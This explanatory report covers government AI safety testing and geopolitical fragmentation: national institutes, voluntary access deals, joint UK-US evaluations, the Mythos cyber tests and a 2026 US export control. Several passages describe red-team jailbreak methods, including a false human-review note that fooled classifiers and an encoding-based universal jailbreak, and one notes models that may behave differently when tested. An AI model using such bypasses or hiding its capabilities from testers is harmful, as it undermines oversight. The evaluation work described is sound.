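# How geopolitical fragmentation affects international AI safety testing

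## Government testing of AI models and what it needs from other countries

Since late 2023, several governments have run their own tests of advanced AI models, alongside the tests that developers run on their own products. These tests, usually called evaluations, are structured trials of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. They mostly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main worries are that models could help with cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, or manipulate people. Scientists, engineers and former intelligence officers do the testing in government bodies generally called national institutes.

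Most government AI testing institutes belong to countries that build no frontier models. A medicines regulator can keep a foreign drug off the market until its maker hands over the trial data, so the maker's location matters little. Nearly all AI institutes lack that power. They test what a foreign company agrees to show them, and the company's own government may also want a say in what it shares.

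### Testing a capability and testing a safeguard

A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes two tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which they could do much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. In the other, four experts tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refused at first, but after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

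The network attack is a capability test, which measures what the model can do when nothing restricts it. The anthrax exercise is a safeguard test, which measures how much effort it takes to get past the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The longer experts need, the better the safeguard, so six hours is a better result than ten minutes but a worse one than a month.

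Testers need to measure a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. A very capable model may have strong safeguards, while a weak model may have almost none, which matters little because it can do less. If a tester measures capability with the safeguards switched on and the model refuses to design a toxin, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to. Poor elicitation causes a similar error. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and computing power to bring out a model's full ability, and a tester who does it badly will report that the model is safer than it is. A low score in a capability test is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would be another reason to distrust a reassuring result.

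### Why the date of release matters

If testers find a problem before release, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model, or hold it back. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that simulates attackers, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. After release, people are already exposed to any risk the testers find. The developer of a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or chosen partners, can still repair the service. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the copies are on computers it does not control.

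Early testing also gives governments some warning. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the people who run hospitals and power grids would want to know before the model is widely available.

Testing after release is still worth doing, because people discover new attacks and developers change their models. In 2024, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* claimed the first evaluations by any government "before and after release". Anyone with an account can test the public version of a model once it is released. Testing before release is more useful, but only those whom the developer invites can do it, and money does not remove the need for that consent. New York State launched a testing programme in November 2026 with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million partnership, but it can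 study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

### The national institutes

The UK's AI safety institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States launched its own the same month. Others followed within about a year. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, written before Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, describes the institutes' initial positions.

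| Body | Start | Early funding | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | £100 million through 2030 | Concentrates on the most advanced models; has an office in San Francisco |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | $10 million | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | €46.5 million for setting up | Enforces the EU's AI Act as well as testing |
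| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | – | Many members work part-time and keep their jobs in industry |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | $50 million grant, running from October 2022 | A new role for an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million | Splits its research between government projects and academic ones |

South Korea, France, Australia and Kenya also set up or announced institutes. In November 2024, ten members, counting the EU as one, held the first meeting of an international network. The New York Times also lists China and India among the countries with similar bodies. Of all these bodies, only the EU AI Office has regulatory power.

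Both founding institutes changed their names and remits in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute and said that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes this as backpedalling on a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation, though he acknowledges that the change could be called largely cosmetic. It probably was cosmetic for the testing of dangerous capabilities, since the institute still describes its work as testing leading systems before their public release and informing policymakers "across the UK and allied governments".

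The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that bear on national security, and examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Kraus notes that CAISI was also told to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which gave it the job of resisting regulation by some of the governments whose institutes it works with.

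The body was called CAISI for most of 2025 and 2026, but by the autumn of 2026 it had become CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the new acronym, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an order that federal agencies stop saying "artificial intelligence", which presumably led to the change.

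AISI's annual funding is roughly six to nine times CAISI's, depending on the source. The usual comparison, from the New York Times, is misleading because it sets £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for AISI over several years against about $10 million for CAISI over one year, a ratio of nearly fifty to one. In October 2025 DSIT, the department that houses AISI, gave it £240 million for a spending period that ends in 2029/30 (*£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*). Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, which is about $88 million at the New York Times's exchange rate, or nearly nine times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI has roughly 100 employees, so CAISI would have about thirty.

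The funding gap may be growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms the sum was in the Budget. CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July. A bill before Congress would raise it to $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

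### Where the developers are

The United States has the best access to the developers but one of the smaller testing institutes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, and nearly all their serious competitors are Chinese. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though an American company owns it. Twelve jurisdictions have an institute or have announced one, and ten of them are outside the United States and China, where nearly all frontier development happens. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in the Treasury's announcement that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but its testers currently have little to test that was built in Britain.

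The other ten have reasons to test American models that CAISI has already tested, even though the models are the same in every country and a second test takes up the developer's time and creates one more place from which secrets can leak. One reason is trust, since a government responsible for its own hospitals and networks will want evidence that it can check. Another is skill, since other testers may find problems that CAISI misses. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing, because companies choose what to publish, but it does count against the idea that the home government's test makes all others redundant.

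### Five things a foreign tester needs

An institute in Ottawa or Tokyo needs five things to test an American model a month before its release, and people outside the institute control nearly all of them.

1. The model itself. Before release it exists only on computers that the developer controls, and the developer can simply decline to give the institute access. The developer's government can also step in, either with an export control (a rule that requires a licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign place or person) or just by asking. Nobody can withhold an open-weight model once it is out, but until that day its developer has the same hold over testers as any other.

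2. A version with the safeguards reduced. Without it, refusals spoil the capability test. The developer has to prepare this version and has good reason to hesitate, since it is the most dangerous form in which the model exists. The developer's government has the same reason. A tester who doesn't get it can try to break the safeguards by force, as AISI's team did with the anthrax questions, but then much of the available time goes on the lock and less on what is behind it. With open weights the tester can train the refusals away without help.

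3. Technical help from the developer. Someone has to explain which tools the model works best with, how the monitoring operates, and whether an odd result is a finding or a fault in the connection. Only the developer knows, and it may regard the answers as trade secrets. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. A home government can at least try to legislate for it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a US bill of November 2026 that would oblige developers to give the National Security Agency information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency is American, and a foreign institute would have to hope that it shares.

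4. Expert knowledge of the threat. To judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help an attacker, the tester must know which steps attackers find hard, and much of that knowledge is classified. Intelligence services and weapons laboratories can withhold it, including those of the tester's own country. AISI is well placed here: Transformer notes its partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The US institute has worked with the Department of Energy on nuclear questions. A country with no nuclear weapons and a small intelligence service has to borrow such knowledge or do without. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the November bill, says that private testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace government reviews. Foreign officials have much the same problem in Washington,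 whatever clearance they hold at home, unless their governments have an agreement.

5. Permission to share the result. The developer may have made confidentiality a condition of access, and its government may object to publication on security grounds. There is a respectable reason for both, which is that a full account of how a safeguard failed is also a set of instructions. AISI itself keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The tester's own government can impose silence too. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

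A government institute that loses access to a model has to stop testing it, and everyone can see that the test has stopped. If the institute loses only the version with reduced safeguards, or the developer's engineers stop answering questions, the test continues but produces a lower score. Readers may then be unable to tell whether the score is low because the model is less dangerous or because the test was weaker.

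### Three forms of fragmentation

Geopolitical fragmentation is the division of states into groups that limit how much they cooperate or share technology or information with one another. In AI testing, it occurs between rivals, between allies, and between states that have access to the models and states that don't. Measures that address one of these divisions may not help with the others.

The rivals are the United States and China. Kraus writes that talk of an AI race has intensified in American politics since 2022, and that the Biden administration expanded controls on chip exports to hold back Chinese AI. An American developer has little reason to give an unreleased model to a Chinese institute, and a Chinese developer has as little reason to cooperate with CAISI, whose remit includes looking for hidden flaws in adversaries' models. A tester in either country may not get any of the five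 inputs from the other, and so relies on whatever anyone can download or buy.

Allies, chiefly the United States, the UK and the EU, have disagreed more about regulation than about security. Kraus records that the Trump administration lobbied against efforts to implement the EU's AI Act, and that the American and British governments both refused to sign the statement of the 2025 Paris summit. He does not attribute all the disagreement to Trump, noting that France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, with its own start-up Mistral in mind. He also lists contacts that continued, among them a memorandum between the British and Canadian institutes and joint testing by several institutes. Kraus treats these as exceptions to a general retreat, but they may matter most for testing, since engineers can compare results even when relations between their governments are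 cool. They still need access, which among allies depends mostly on goodwill.

Some states can lack access to models even without a political dispute. A developer close to a release has few engineers to spare and a model it does not want to leak, so it will prefer to work with one or two institutes that offer something in return. Britain's AISI can offer a hundred staff and free security work. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make its Mythos model public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Canada and Japan did not receive it, though both are friendly countries with their own institutes. Kenya has no frontier developer and little to bargain with, so it depends on what the better-placed institutes decide to share.

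## Voluntary access agreements between companies and foreign testers

Anthropic chose to share Mythos with AISI in April 2026, though no British law required it to. AISI gets other unreleased American models in the same way. The institute tests each model and reports back to the developer, which can decline to share its next one.

### How the arrangement began

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers agreed to a voluntary scheme under which government institutes could test new models before release, according to Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*. On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their two institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary published the next day, lists what the institutes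 "intend to" do: develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore exchanging staff, and run at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model", which would not require anyone's permission. They would share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed, so an institute that has promised a developer confidentiality cannot pass on its findings unless the developer agrees. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the two would share access to models, which the government's summary does not mention.

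Neither government could lend the other a company's model, so each institute also needed its own agreements with developers. OpenAI reached one with the British institute in June 2024, according to Dataconomy (2024). In August the US institute, then known as US AISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, though Dataconomy described the details of OpenAI's as "scarce". NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, said that the institute would give the two companies feedback "in close collaboration" with the British one. By the end of the year the two institutes had gone further than the memorandum envisaged and had jointly tested two models before release.

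### One test, from access to publication

The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. In their technical report on it, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe most of the stages of a pre-deployment test.

The institutes worked on a version that Anthropic had not yet released, and each ran its own tests while comparing methods with the other. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), over the following year the company gave government testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, prototypes of safeguards not yet in use, details of how the safeguards worked, and a record of known weaknesses. It also let them see the scores that its classifiers, the filters that look for harmful exchanges, gave to each attempt. A tester who can see the score knows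 how close a blocked request came to getting through and can adjust the next one, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that the request was blocked.

The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for what they call a "limited period" and do not give the number of days. They say that because time was short, users will probably find better ways to draw out the model's abilities, and more thorough ways past its safeguards, than the testers did.

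Elicitation took up a good part of that period. Staff first ran the tests on a small set of practice tasks, read the results by hand, and changed the prompts and test environment to remove faults that might have held the model back, before running the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sent it the task and a list of tools, the model proposed a command, and the program ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the output. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Where a user could easily tell success from failure, the testers often gave the model several attempts and counted the task as solved if any of them worked. This is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can also keep trying.

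Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after it. A developer can therefore act on a warning well before the public learns of it, but the public then cannot tell whether the developer acted.

Anthropic's 2025 account gives examples of repairs made after such testing. Government testers found they could get past Anthropic's classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and the company patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak, which bypasses safeguards for many different harmful requests, by encoding the exchanges. Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguard. The company is describing its own diligence, but the examples are specific, and NIST also credits OpenAI and Anthropic with security improvements that resulted from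 CAISI's work with AISI.

The last stage is publication, when the institutes choose what to leave out. AISI did not publish its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the joint report gives no reason. The tests had no pass mark, and the two institutes warn readers not to treat any of the results as an indication of whether the model is "safe or appropriate for release".

### What the two joint tests found

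The clearest result, reported in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, was that testers could get past the model's built-in safeguards. The American testers did so in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and the British testers, who added some of their own, did so routinely. The institutes noted that other models had the same weakness and that developers have further ways of preventing misuse.

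Most of the capability results were closer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of three comparison models solved 14. Claude did better at improving machine-learning software, with an average score of 57% against 48%. The biology results illustrate the effect of elicitation. When the model answered multiple-choice research questions unaided, it scored well below human experts on most topics. When the American testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

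The second test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, covered hacking, biology and software development but not safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of the same 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of four challenges. With so few tasks, the standard error on a score of 45% is about eight percentage points, so the gap is suggestive at most. On AISI's own challenges, o1 did no better than the best older model at "apprentice" level and worse at the easiest level, where it scored 79% against 90%.

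OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some planned safeguards and made mistakes in formatting its output and using tools. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but they acknowledged that a better-tuned version might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version. This is a serious limit on a pre-release test, because the public gets a different version from the one tested.

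Together, the two reports also show how much a score depends on method. In November, the best score on AISI's apprentice-level tasks among Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the three models it was compared with was 36%. In December, the same four models were compared with o1, and the best of them scored 46%. The difference presumably comes from the number of attempts or the software around the model.

The American institute could also call on other parts of its government. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read o1's attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

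### Which terms are public

The British government has published general memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of which is mainly about testing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers public services and data centres before security, where cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI. It does not commit OpenAI to giving access before release. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) goes further and gives AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models. It lasts 36 months, but does not define "priority" or specify whether access begins before release. Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Anthropic's memorandum, from February 2025, is the oldest of the three, and ITPro's *UK government signs up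 Anthropic to improve public services* describes its subject as the use of Claude in public services.

Less is public about the agreements that govern the tests. NIST's announcement of CAISI's latest agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes them but does not include their text. According to the announcement, CAISI tests models before release, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Neither the announcement nor the memoranda with OpenAI and Google specify how many days testers get, how much computing they can use, or whether the developer may review or block publication. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how thorough the testing was or know what findings were left out of the published results.

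### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

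ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI all agreed to give their models to both CAISI and AISI, but that day's announcements include a new AISI agreement only for Microsoft. Google DeepMind already had an agreement with AISI, and UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* refers to two years of earlier collaboration that included model testing. xAI signed only with the US government.

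| Developer | With CAISI | With AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testing agreement of August 2024, since updated | Voluntary testing; separate memorandum on public services, February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Testing agreement of August 2024, since updated | Agreement of June 2024; wider memorandum, July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Testing agreement, May 2026 | Earlier model testing; "priority technical access" under a memorandum of December 2025 |
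| Microsoft | Testing agreement, May 2026 | Research partnership, May 2026 |
| xAI | Testing agreement, May 2026 | None announced in May 2026 |

Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI also differ from each other. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft says that both include work to test its frontier models. With CAISI, it will develop shared datasets and procedures for testing how its systems fail or can be misused. With AISI, it will research methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and study how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers the same research but does not mention access before release. CAISI's agreements provide for access before release, testing in classified facilities, and evaluators from across the US government.

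The purpose of the American agreements has also changed. In 2024 the US institute planned to advise developers together with its British partner. NIST's 2026 announcement mentions no foreign partner and lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the agreements' purposes. The change doesn't prevent a company from also sharing a model with the British institute, but CAISI's agreements no longer seem designed with that in mind.

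### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the general public because of its hacking abilities. AISI published its findings six days later. AISI did not state in its post when its access began, so the test may have taken longer than six days.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to find and exploit a single weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. This is harder because the attacker has to carry what it learns from one machine to the next. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model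 had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers and never reached the equipment. But its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of its computing budget, so a better-funded attacker might do better than AISI did.

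Three successes in ten attempts show that the attack is possible, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it would work. The usual exact method gives a range of 7% to 65% for the true success rate. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and that it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The increase from three to six could be due to chance. The industrial result is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that simulation before.

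Officials in Canada and Japan did not have the model, but they could read AISI's post. It independently supported at least part of Anthropic's claim, which some people suspected was exaggerated. It also gave officials a reason to press hospitals and small firms to follow AISI's advice to install security updates, restrict access and keep good logs. AISI has described the simulated network in a research paper, so an institute with its own engineers could build a similar one and test whatever models it can get. Researchers could also combine AISI's findings with other public evidence, as the research organisation Epoch AI later did.

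The advance warning was short. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by mid-May, AISI had found both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well ahead of its estimated trend, in which AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months.

The officials could not check AISI's results. A Canadian tester had no way to repeat the ten attempts, add the missing defenders, or try the model on a copy of a Canadian power company's network. AISI had left open whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, and the officials had to wait for AISI to return to that question or for Anthropic to give another tester access.

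### Whether consent is a good basis for testing

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its quick results. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet within a year of their founding, and CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without the power to require companies to provide models. Legislation would probably have taken longer, and the tests it specified might have been out of date by the time it passed.

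A better argument for voluntary agreements is that they allow deeper cooperation. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to write one that requires engineers to say which part of a safeguard worries them or to answer a message the same afternoon. Anthropic says that it was in daily contact with the government testers at critical times, and that long collaboration helped them find more complex faults than a single test would. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says that the institute's work benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. A company has more reason to be frank with testers if it expects help in return than if it expects a fine. However, all this testimony comes from participants who are pleased with the arrangement, and it concerns two of the best-connected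 institutes in the world. An institute with a smaller staff and no intelligence service to call on might sign the same agreement and get only a login and a contact address.

The main objection to voluntary agreements is that they give the institute no right to access. Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1, a successor model, from AISI without explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The company also decides when a tester gets a model, and a late start can mean missing the period before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out. It chooses the testers too. Only one foreign government body got Mythos Preview, and even the EU AI Office, which has regulatory power, did not.

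Being chosen by a company as a tester may also affect what an institute is willing to publish. Digital Watch reports that critics worry industry could gain undue influence over the institutes' agendas, and ties between the two have grown since. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control. That is roughly a fifth of the project's total of more than £27 million, to which Microsoft also contributed. The British government is also asking some of the same companies for help with schools, public services and data centres. An official who wants to publish something embarrassing about a model has to consider how it might affect next year's access and possibly a colleague's negotiations with the company.

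The published record gives this suspicion only limited support. The institutes reported that they could routinely get past Claude's safeguards, and AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. One would not expect either finding from a timid institute. But such findings are less awkward for a company when all its competitors share them, and a high score for dangerous capability, like the one AISI gave Mythos Preview, is also a kind of advertisement. A finding that one company's safeguards were clearly worse than its rivals' would be stronger evidence against the suspicion. Outsiders cannot know whether AISI has made such a finding and kept it private.

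The institutes and their governments have answers to some of these concerns. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The memorandum with Google DeepMind states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competing for government contracts. To address the shortage of time, the two institutes said in 2024 that they planned longer tests after release. AISI also says its two purposes are to inform governments and to help developers strengthen their systems, so it would not regard closeness to the companies as a fault in itself.

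Under voluntary agreements, foreign testers have no legal right to access models. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he conceded that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But his conversations with the Americans had made him "very confident" that the testing would go ahead.

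## Export controls applied to AI models

A developer willing to share a model with a foreign tester may still need permission from its own government. For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the US Commerce Department before it could let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered a customer in Toronto, a British tester at AISI and any Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

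### How an export control works

Most American exports need no licence. The exceptions are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the application. The exporter may not export the item until BIS grants the licence.

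BIS normally creates these requirements by publishing rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need sign-off from the other departments.

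An export can take place entirely within the United States. Suppose an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its California office. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to India, the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents. The company must also "release" technology or source code to the foreigner, and much of the legal argument in June was about the meaning of that word.

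### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

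Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026).

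Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but it cannot distinguish a Canadian in Ohio from an American there. Tech Policy Press notes that export controls were designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item between parties. An exporter of machine tools can check a buyer before each shipment, whereas Anthropic was answering requests from around the world at all hours.

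Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

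Foreign users of Mythos 5 may have waited longer. On 30 June, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including international ones. By then it no longer needed a licence for any of them. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored, but did not specify whether this included every foreign partner.

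### The security case and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick said he feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The Amazon finding made this more pressing. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a foreign intelligence service that could defeat them would have something close to Mythos 5 for the price of a subscription. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Semafor, officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

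Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so a ban would not have denied Chinese intelligence any capability that the Amazon report had demonstrated.

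The company also objected to the standard. It believes that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. It still said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

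Outsiders cannot fully settle the dispute. Anthropic made the comparisons itself and had a commercial interest in resuming sales. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluation on 18 June, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The department does not appear to have published one. Kessler told the House committee that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such work. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards warranted an emergency order, unless CAISI reached that view only after the order was issued.

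The comparisons show that this bypass yielded little, but they also leave open the possibility that a well-funded intelligence service might find a worse one, which is part of the government's concern. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one member claimed that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but not that it had found these bypasses, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The member's claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the narrower ones disclosed to the company were harmless or minor.

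Even on the government's account, an export control was an odd remedy for a weak safeguard, because an American criminal could use the same bypass. Export law governs who receives a product and does little to regulate its safety. An export control is much better suited to the concern about the South Korean partner. Anthropic eventually addressed the bypass by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

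### The two legal grounds

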